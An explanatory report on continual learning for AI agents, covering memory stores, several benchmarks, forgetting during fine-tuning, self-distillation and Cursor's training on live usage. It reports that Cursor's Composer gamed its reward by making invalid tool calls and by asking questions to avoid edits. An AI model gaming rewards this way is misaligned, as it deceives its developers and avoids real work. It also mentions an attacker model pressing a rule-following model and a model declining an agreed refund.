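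Part of the benefit depends on how well the model manages its notes. IT之家 reports that the stronger models needed no step-by-step guidance to go through a cycle of failing, reflecting, testing an explanation and writing down a rule. Older models sometimes needed explicit instructions to read their notes, test assumptions and save what they had verified. In one experiment Lorica describes, such instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. A developer who tries memory with poor instructions could easily conclude that memory doesn't work.

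An empty store is also a weak baseline. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports that on CL-Bench, agents that simply kept their earlier work in the context window did better than agents with dedicated memory products. A developer with a short sequence of tasks may not need a memory product.

Another of Anthropic's experiments used company documents instead of the agent's own past attempts. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that Claude received about 350,000 internal documents (some 420 million tokens) from the software company Stainless and built a wiki from them by dreaming. Claude's answers to 25 test questions met 13% of the grading criteria with a wiki built from 2 sessions and 48% with one built from 128 sessions.

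However, the finished wiki did worse than ordinary search. When Claude searched the original documents without a wiki, it met 53% of the criteria according to PyTorchKR, or 54% according to IT之家. With both the wiki and search, it met 61%. The wiki's score rose from 13% to 48% as the model put more work into it, but adding the wiki to search improved the result by only 7 or 8 points on 25 questions.

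The wiki helped when answers required facts from several documents. On such questions about company mergers, Claude met 87% of the criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. PyTorchKR reports no clear benefit in a task where a single document usually contained the answer. Lorica adds that a wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

The format of shared notes also affected how many facts they preserved. In a contract analysis task, several agents updated one table at the same time, and only 41 of the 57 required facts remained. When the agents rebuilt the record with one page per contract and quoted the terms word for word, they captured all 57.

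### Many notes or few

Anthropic also had two models play the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players earn badges by defeating the leaders of gyms. Each model had a folder for notes and played for about 10,000 steps. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* gives the totals:

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 3 |
| Characters written | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
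| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, item and character, according to Qubit. The game kept changing, so these notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 kept tested strategies and rules that it would otherwise have lost. It didn't write down its money or position, which it could read off the screen at any time.

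It makes sense for an agent to save what would be hard to find out again, but this comparison can't show how much doing so helps. Fable 5 came out more than a year after Sonnet 3.7 and is a much stronger model, so it might have earned four badges even if it had taken notes the way Sonnet did, or taken none at all. Thomas adds in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described only one game for each model, so luck may have played a part. To isolate the effect of note-taking, researchers would need to have the same model play many games with different instructions about what to save.

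The experiment with the mistaken location note, which a dream corrected, came from a later part of the game and was closer to a controlled comparison. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A building where players heal their Pokémon stands by the entrance, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain. In the run that kept this note, Claude fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

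In the other run, Claude had the corrected note, went straight back into the cave, and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps. Apart from the dream, the two runs started from the same notes, and it is easy to trace how the wrong note led to the wrong turn. But this is only one pair of runs, and neither shows how an agent with no note about the building would have done.

### Work that returns or builds on earlier work

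Continual-ARC is a benchmark that tests whether agents improve through experience, partly by bringing back puzzles they have already seen. Lorica describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but made little use of these rules. The framework selected six memory entries before seeing the task, so the agent received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back and its rule was available.

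A developer who looked only at the final score might blame the rules and spend weeks rewriting them. Logging which entries reach the agent would immediately show that the fault is in retrieval. Lorica suggests keeping a small, easily accessible index that points to detailed records, and retesting retrieval as the store grows, since six retrieved entries cover a smaller share of a larger store.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 tasks, each with five levels, and the agent must pass one level to unlock the next. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes matter to the team, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result, and finally writes notices for customers. Each level draws on the ones before it. To pass a level, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist,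 which has 27 items on average.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with the weights fixed and the memory carried from task to task. In one full run, each agent could submit its work once per level. In another, an agent that failed was told what kind of mistake it had made and could submit again. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.17% of levels in the first run and 47.67% in the second. In the second run, it completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks, and its cost rose from $411 to $721. Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better in the second run, and the median gain was 5.33 percentage points.

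The harness had a large effect. In the second run, the same six models passed on average 11.42 percentage points more levels with the Hermes-Agent harness than with OpenClaw. Harnesses differ in how they handle tools and context as well as memory, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the difference came from better use of experience.

None of these numbers measures the benefit of memory, because the second run combines feedback with another attempt, which would help some agents by luck alone. The researchers say that isolating retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each task and keeps everything else the same. In the second run, Claude Code with Opus 5 passed level one in 103 tasks, and levels two to five in 68, 47, 40 and 28. Fewer tasks reached each successive level, so these counts don't show a steady decline in the pass rate. Of the tasks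 that reached each level, the agent passed 66% at level two, 69% at level three, 85% at level four and 70% at level five. The agent may have learned as it went, or the remaining tasks may just have been easier.

### When the remembered fact changes

Mishra and Mishra built their benchmark, MERIT, so that an agent cannot succeed on certain tasks without memory. Its tasks are in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and come in sequences of four to six sessions. For example, a customer might agree to a $20 refund in one session, then change it to $35 with the agent in a second. In a third, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent must issue $35.

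A program checks that the amount does not appear in the third session's inputs or in the company's data. A run counts as a success only if the agent pays the refund during that session. In early tests, some agents paid refunds as soon as they were told about them, which made the later session look like a success.

The study compares six conditions: no memory, full transcripts of earlier sessions, past records retrieved by embedding similarity, a summary that a model rewrites after each session, a fact store in which new values replace old ones, and a hybrid that combines the fact store with retrieval. The main tests used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as agents.

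When a task depended on a single fact that had not changed, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded without memory, but succeeded 55% to 100% of the time with each of the memory designs. The designs differed much more when the fact had changed. The table gives each design's lowest and highest success rates on these changed-fact tasks across the three kinds of work and the three models. The hybrid's range is for GPT-4.1 mini alone. The costs are for simple customer-support tasks with GPT-4.1 mini and include the memory system's own model calls.

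| Memory design | Success when the fact had changed | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–5% | $0.46 |
| Full transcripts | 95–100% | $1.26 |
| Retrieval by embedding | 30–95% | $0.73 |
| Rewritten summary | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| Fact store | 70–100% | $0.66 |
| Hybrid | 50–80% | $1.11 |

Retrieval did worst because a search can return both the old value and the new one without showing which is current. It was also the least predictable design. In three repetitions of the customer-support test with newly generated tasks, the same model scored 45%, 90% and 75%. Adding retrieval to a fact store worsened the results because it brought back old values that the fact store had replaced.

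Even an agent that retrieved the right value often failed to use it. In 55 of the changed-fact tasks, embedding retrieval gave GPT-4.1 mini text containing the latest value, but the agent acted on that value in only 30. In the other 25 (45%), it sometimes chose the old value, averaged the two or asked the user. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower, because a person who checked 100 cases agreed with the automatic count in 93 and found that in the other seven the agent had used a value that the program failed to recognise.

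Old values were only one cause of failure. With full transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini almost always picked the latest value. But on some tasks that required several facts at once, it left out at least one in up to half of the cases where all of them were in its context.

Mishra and Mishra also planted outdated records in the memory used for customer support. At a corruption rate of 30%, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 points. The fact store's success rate fell by 20 points, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

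How developers build a memory design can matter as much as which design they choose. A summary made by cutting off old text scored 0%, 15% and 0% on changed facts in the three kinds of work, while a summary written by a model scored 100%, 70% and 100%. With a fact store that used hand-written patterns to find facts, the agent solved all the IT tasks that required several facts, but it solved only 40% when a language model found the facts instead.

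All the designs are cheap at these prices. In customer support, the fact store produced about 4,800 extra successes per extra dollar, so it would pay for itself if a success were worth more than a fiftieth of a cent. Full transcripts produced 1,200 to 1,750 extra successes per dollar across the three kinds of work, and their cost grows with every session. For a company with real customers, a wrong refund would cost far more than the memory does, so reliability is a better reason than price to choose one design over another.

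Retrieval was still weak with newer models. In a smaller customer-support test, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75% with retrieval and 100% with a summary or a fact store. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75% with full transcripts, but for a different reason. It quoted the revised refund correctly and then declined to pay it, because the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. A real company might well want that caution, though it counts as a failure on the benchmark.

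MERIT's tasks are artificial, with scripted users and only ten sequences for each combination of work type and difficulty. The design also makes memory look as useful as possible, because the agent can't find the needed fact anywhere else. In real work, an agent can often look up such facts in the customer's file.

An agent with memory can perform worse than one without it. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which an agent with no memory scored 0.31 after the facts had changed. An agent that only added new records scored 0.21, as did one that replaced old values with the latest, so overwriting is not always enough to prevent the problem.

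### Which tasks gain most

An agent gains most from stored experience when its task depends on information that is still true and that it can't easily find during the task. Database questions and MERIT's single-fact tasks are examples. Memory adds little when the task contains everything the agent needs. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini solved between 83% and 100% of the MERIT tasks that did not depend on earlier sessions.

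In tests by Lee and colleagues, memory helped an agent more reliably with familiar apps than with new ones. In AppWorld, an agent does everyday tasks through the programming interfaces of simulated apps. On the standard test, its average score rose from 75.4 without memory to between 79.3 and 80.8 with the three earlier memory systems. On a harder test that required apps the agent had not met before, it scored 72.7 without memory and between 70.0 and 73.4 with it. In retail customer service, all three systems slightly lowered the agent's score. The agent already scored 86.8 there without memory, so memory could disrupt more tasks than it could fix.

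Notes can also help an agent repeat work more efficiently without making it any better at new problems. Training may help more with new problems. In an experiment that Lorica describes, training a small model with guidance from a stronger one raised its success rate on unseen puzzles from about 18% to 62%, although some of the gain came from learning to use the agent framework.

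## How is experience trained into a model's weights?

An agent has to look up a stored note before using it but can use a trained habit without looking anything up. However, a developer can't copy a repair record directly into the weights. The developer has to turn the record into a training signal, either an example to copy or a score for what the agent did, and then run a procedure that uses that signal to adjust the weights.

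### From a user's reaction to a training signal

At the support desk, feedback on the agent's reply can come from edits staff make before sending it, the customer's rating, and whether the ticket is reopened. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for training models on records of their use, describes treating an edit as a preference for the edited reply over the original, and a reopened ticket as a negative outcome. Programming agents also get feedback from tests, which show whether their code runs. These signals only approximate what the company wants, since a customer may give up without reopening a ticket and a program may pass its tests but still be wrong.

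Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published a simple example of turning reactions into rewards. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

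$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. On the same number of requests, that would leave the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions.

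### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The simpler way to train on a record is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a good response $y$ to a situation $x$, such as an expert's reply to a login complaint, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own response, and the developer makes that response more or less likely depending on how well it worked. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and the two losses look much alike:

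$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -A(x, y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The advantage $A$ is positive for responses that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model attempts each task several times, and the developer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. A support agent gets only one attempt at each real customer's problem, so its developer needs another way to estimate the expected reward.

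Training is on-policy when the responses it uses come from the model in its current state. An expert's responses are off-policy data, and so are the model's own responses from last month if the developer has updated it since. Off-policy data can give a biased picture of which actions work, and it may also make the model forget more of what it learned before.

### Why new training damages old abilities

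A toy model with two weights scores whether to run the sync tool, where 1 means run it and 0 means don't. Its input $x_1$ is 1 if the customer can't log in, and $x_2$ is 1 if she has recently changed her email address. The score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Training on cases like the March repair, where both inputs are 1, has set $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, which gives these cases the correct score of 1.

Now the developer trains the model on customers who can't log in but haven't changed their address. The sync tool doesn't help them, so the correct score is 0, but the model gives 0.5. Training lowers $w_1$ to 0. $w_2$ stays the same, because $x_2$ is 0 in all the new examples and so $w_2$ has no effect on their scores. The model now scores the new cases correctly, but it has half forgotten the March case, whose score has dropped from 1 to 0.5 even though no new example contradicted it.

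Weights of $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ would have handled both kinds of case. Training didn't find them because nothing in the new examples pushed $w_2$ up. A language model has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many abilities at once, so the same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more, while *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness after further training.

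### Replay, penalties and added weights

Long before language models, researchers developed three families of remedies, which IBM lists as replay, regularisation and dynamic architectures. In replay, the developer mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. If the tiny model is trained on March cases alongside the new ones, its weights move to $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, and it gets both right. Replay works well, but the number of old examples grows with experience. A company may also be unable to keep them all, or may never have had them, for example if it started from a model that another company trained.

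Regularisation makes it costly to change weights that matter to old tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the model's old answers depend on it. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the overall strength of the penalty. In the tiny model, both weights matter equally to the March case, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a new loss of $\frac{1}{2}w_1^2$, training stops at $w_1 = 0.25$. The new cases score 0.25 when they should score 0, and the March case scores 0.75 when it should score 1. Raising $\lambda$ would bring the March case closer to its correct score but leave the new cases further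 from theirs. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't raise $w_2$ to make up for lowering $w_1$.

Dynamic architectures add new weights for new tasks. A popular method for language models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large table of weights $W$ and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. While the addition is in place, it can still interfere with old abilities, and it can hold only a limited amount of new material. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

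Methods like these already seem useful in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones still in production, and Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. These were not language models, and predicting when a machine needs maintenance is a much narrower job than a support agent's.

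### Changing only a few memory slots

A newer approach is to look for the few weights that can store a piece of knowledge without disturbing other knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with a memory layer in place of one ordinary layer. The memory layer is part of the model's weights, not a separate store of notes. It has a million slots, each a row of trainable numbers. For each token, the model does four parallel lookups and reads 32 slots in each.

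Training every slot that the model reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore look for slots that the model reads often for the new material and rarely otherwise. They borrow a formula from document search, where it picks out words that are typical of one document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

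The count $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ in the new batch, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general text (1,000 in the experiments), and $b(i)$ is how many of those use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 10% of the reads in the new batch but appears in all 1,000 background batches. Its score is $0.1 \times \log 1 = 0$. If another slot accounts for only 1% of the reads but appears in nine background batches, its score is $0.01 \times \log(1001/10) \approx 0.046$. Training changes the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

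Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to models with about 1.3 billion weights. Each training step used many paraphrases of a single fact, and sparse memory fine-tuning changed only 500 slots per step. Scores on a different set of general-knowledge questions then dropped by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. In another test, the models learned from 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles. All three methods reached the same score on the new material, and the sparse method again caused much less forgetting.

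These models were small, and most existing models don't have memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the layers to models that have already been trained. It also found little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' ability to solve maths problems. In both papers, the models mainly learn facts, which an agent could also look up. It is less clear whether a few slots can hold a skill such as diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

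### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts

Another line of work leaves the model's structure alone and changes where the training examples come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions by imitation and dozens by RL, then tested them on unrelated abilities. The RL versions got better at the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities. The versions trained by imitation could reach similar scores on the new task, but they lost much more of their old abilities.

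The researchers' explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and RL tends to find one close to the model's existing behaviour. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new policy $q$ and an old one $p$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose that before training, the support agent repairs a login with the sync tool 40% of the time, repairs it by editing the login record 10% of the time, and fails the other 50%. If RL rewards any repair that works, the agent ideally keeps the successful methods in the same proportion, using the sync tool 80% of the time and editing the record 20% of the time. Its divergence from its original behaviour is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the agent instead imitates an expert who always edits the record, it learns to do the same, and the divergence is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.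 Both agents now fix every login, but the imitator's behaviour has changed much more.

To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small image network to recognise odd and even digits, where any digit of the right kind counted as correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. Distance on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with between 34% and 58% for several measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it accounted for 71%. (These figures use the divergence from old policy to new. The reverse direction, as in the formula above, did slightly worse on the digit task, at 93%.)

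They then worked out which set of correct labels was closest to what the network already did, and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot even less than it had with RL. In this experiment at least, RL offered no special protection against forgetting, and imitation was safe when its examples were close enough to the network's existing behaviour. Ordinary imitation does harm by pulling the model towards somebody else's way of doing things.

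*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the internal circuits of a 3-billion-weight model after imitation and after RL, and found that RL preserved more of them but learned the new task more slowly. A company that needs its agent to learn a new product quickly may prefer imitation and accept some forgetting.

### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a reward, but many companies have only examples of good work. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use such examples on-policy. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the task and writes a response. The teacher is also given an expert's example, and it computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so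 the student learns from the example without having to copy its wording.

This relies on the model's ability to use an example in its context. On a tool-use test, the untrained model solved 42% of the tasks without an example and all of them with an expert's example in its context. With the example, it also behaved more like the original model than a model trained by imitation did.

The researchers trained separate copies of a model with 7 billion weights on three skills. The table gives accuracy on the new skill and the average score on six tests of older abilities. That average was 65.5 before training.

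| Skill taught | New skill before | New skill, imitation | New skill, self-distillation | Older abilities, imitation | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Some individual scores fell more than the averages did. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with imitation and to 66.8 with self-distillation. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in sequence, it kept earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with imitation.

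The researchers also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for its original training. It got every detail right on 89% of questions after self-distillation and 80% after imitation. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model that hadn't been trained on these facts but was given the right article scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones. For facts like these, a reliable search would make training unnecessary.

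Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation and used 2.5 times as much computation. It did worse than imitation on a 3-billion-weight model, which was not good enough at using examples to teach itself, but it did better on larger models, and its lead grew with model size. Sometimes the student copied the teacher's phrasing, beginning answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text. The method also needs expert examples. Shenfeld and colleagues leave for future work the problem of learning from ordinary user conversations, which make up most of what a deployed agent collects.

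### When the model's own attempts aren't enough

Later experiments have weakened the case that on-policy training prevents forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on a series of tasks with SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. The models forgot more than models trained with GRPO and sometimes collapsed, although both methods are on-policy. The teacher is a version of the student, so an odd habit in one can strengthen the same habit in the other. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) also found that a single badly timed update to the teacher could cause a permanent loss of ability that shorter experiments would have missed.

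Self-distillation can also harm reasoning. *iSDFT* (2026) describes research that links worse reasoning to models expressing less uncertainty as they work. This is a plausible side effect because the student, which often needs to express uncertainty, learns from a teacher that has seen the answer and doesn't need to.

The link between forgetting and distance on the new task also has limits. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old policy on new inputs protects old tasks only if their inputs are similar to the new ones. After training on login complaints, an agent could handle them almost exactly as before but handle refunds differently. To rule this out, a developer would have to keep some refund cases and measure the change on them, which brings back the storage problem that on-policy training seemed to avoid.

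*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that training a robot model on one task after another caused little forgetting when the training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy RL and LoRA. Removing any one of the three caused catastrophic forgetting.

Learning without forgetting does not seem to require on-policy data either. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (October 2026) tested grafting, a model-merging method, on expert solutions, the model's own past successes and new facts. In all three settings, grafting beat on-policy self-distillation on both new and old tasks. This fits the digit-label experiment, where imitation did better than RL once the researchers chose the right examples. Sampling from the current model is a convenient way to keep changes small, but there are others.

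*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why the content of the training signal matters. The theory treats reasoning as a path through a network of steps, some routine and some difficult. Imitating a full solution changes the model's choices at every step, including routine ones that other tasks share. Self-distillation with hints about only the difficult steps changes the model's choices only at those steps. A model can learn a single task with either method, but the methods differ when a second task uses the same routine steps. The theory assumes that tasks don't conflict at the difficult steps, which would not hold if, say, engineers reversed the sync tool.

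### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google has tried to build different speeds of learning into the model itself. Its Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a larger core. While the model is in use, the module updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising, and the core stays frozen. In November 2025, Google published a more general framework, Nested Learning, which treats a network as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update frequency. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts learn more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. At the support desk, a fast part might adapt to one customer's account while a slow part learns how login faults usually work.

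According to IBM's article, a prototype called Hope predicted text better and scored higher on common-sense questions than a standard transformer (the usual design for language models), and it beat several rival designs at finding a particular detail in a long text. These tests measured language modelling and the use of long contexts, so they don't show that an agent could keep what it learned over a year of work. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the publication that the work had not resolved forgetting, though spreading updates over several timescales might reduce interference. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, say the main risks of designs like these include drift, instability, and a mismatch between what the update optimises and what the user needs.

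### Cursor's updates from real use

Cursor first applied RL to live use with Tab, then extended the method to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and calculates a change to all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the data comes from the version that Cursor is training.

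To measure the effect on Composer 1.5, the company gave different versions to different users. With the updated model, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest for so much data, though they could add up with updates every five hours. The measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are weak evidence about abilities that users' reactions don't capture. Training on approval can also have side effects.

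Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding any example where the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. The agent began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

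Both exploits follow from the reward calculation that made Tab work. If a risky action has a negative expected reward and doing nothing earns zero, training favours doing nothing. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back unwanted suggestions, but a programmer who has asked for a repair wants the agent to try. Similarly, a support agent trained to avoid reopened tickets might learn to pass every difficult customer to a colleague.

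Cursor's next models combined several of these methods. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that in training Composer 2.5, released in May, the company inserted short hints at points where the agent had gone wrong and used the model's response to the hint as a teacher. For example, if the agent had called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools. This form of self-distillation within RL identifies which step to change, which a single reward at the end can't do. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, and said this led to more reward exploitation.

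Other developers can now build similar systems with an open-source pipeline, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, that receives users' acceptances and rejections, computes rewards and updates the agent's model. However, few companies have as much feedback as Cursor, where Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from Composer's users so noisy that progress required very large batches, even with data from the current model.

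### Weight updates against examples in context

An agent with little data can instead keep past cases in its context and leave its weights unchanged. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) compared this approach with training the weights. Its system, short for "continual learning as a service", sits behind the interface a developer already uses to call a model. It saves each interaction with its reward, trains a LoRA addition in the background, and loads the updated weights into the running model.

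In their test, an 8-billion-weight model (the defender) had to keep following a set of complex rules while another model (the attacker) tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. Without any adaptation, the defender succeeded 27.2% of the time. It then attempted 100 scenarios once each, in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested it on all five groups after each stage. The table shows averages over nine trials.

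| Method | Success on later, unseen groups | Loss on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| RL with PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| RL with REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final column overstates how well the trained models generalize, because by then they have practised on every scenario in the test. Success on unseen groups is a better guide to general learning, and there self-distillation still scored more than twice as high as examples in context. Self-distillation also learned from text, which is richer feedback than the single number used by the other two training methods.

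The system reuses each stored interaction in several updates, which helps when data is scarce but makes the data increasingly off-policy. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the researchers raised the limit from 1 update per interaction to 25, but became unstable at 50. Self-distillation (SDPO) remained stable at 50. SDPO therefore worked well here, although it had caused severe forgetting in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, possibly because all 100 scenarios here were of the same kind and later training had less to overwrite. "Forgetting" here means getting worse at earlier scenarios, and the table doesn't show whether the model also got worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic.

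The comparison also doesn't settle whether experience is better stored in weights or in notes. The in-context agent read past examples, and Ouyang and colleagues found with ReasoningBank that short lessons can help much more than raw trajectories. An 8-billion-weight model is also far weaker at using its context than a leading commercial one. Still, resisting a persistent attacker is hard to write down as a rule, so one would expect training to have an advantage here.

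### Do agents need weight updates?

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models and predicted that it would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast several months later. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

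Some people doubted that models needed a new way to learn. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, argued that scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

Patel set out the cases for and against weight updates again in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The case against is that models keep getting better at learning within a session. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, a large enough context window could hold six months of work. Training is inefficient, but a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

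Patel replies that a context can't keep growing with every user and every job, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. Between 30% and 50% of a leading lab's computing power goes into serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model, even though it reveals mistakes that no practice task would. Many valuable skills also can't be practised in a simulator, because nobody can run the same election or found the same company a thousand times, the way a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task.

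That last point makes learning from real work more important, but it also makes weight updates harder. Current training methods need far more examples than people do, and Cursor's success depends on an enormous number of short interactions with quick feedback. A company that handles a few hundred unusual faults a year has nothing comparable. It is encouraging that CLaaS learned from 100 single attempts, but a program could score every one, whereas the result of a business decision may take years to appear.

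Weight updates also have a practical drawback that Patel's argument leaves out. Goodhart notes that companies trust today's models partly because the weights don't change, so what worked yesterday should work today. If each customer's agent learned separately, the company would have many different models to secure and keep consistent. If the agents used a memory store instead, the company could at least read what changed.

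By late 2026, each side had some support. In Anthropic's published work on agent memory, agents store experience as text and their weights stay fixed. That may count as the satisfying solution Douglas expected, but it is not the kind Patel wants. Cursor has shown that frequent weight updates from real use are practical for a popular product. The disaster questions suggest that weight updates may add nothing for facts and procedures that an agent can look up. The case for them is stronger for skills that are hard to put into words, if the developer has enough feedback to train on and can detect what the model loses.

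## What can experience gathered under one set of conditions show about another?

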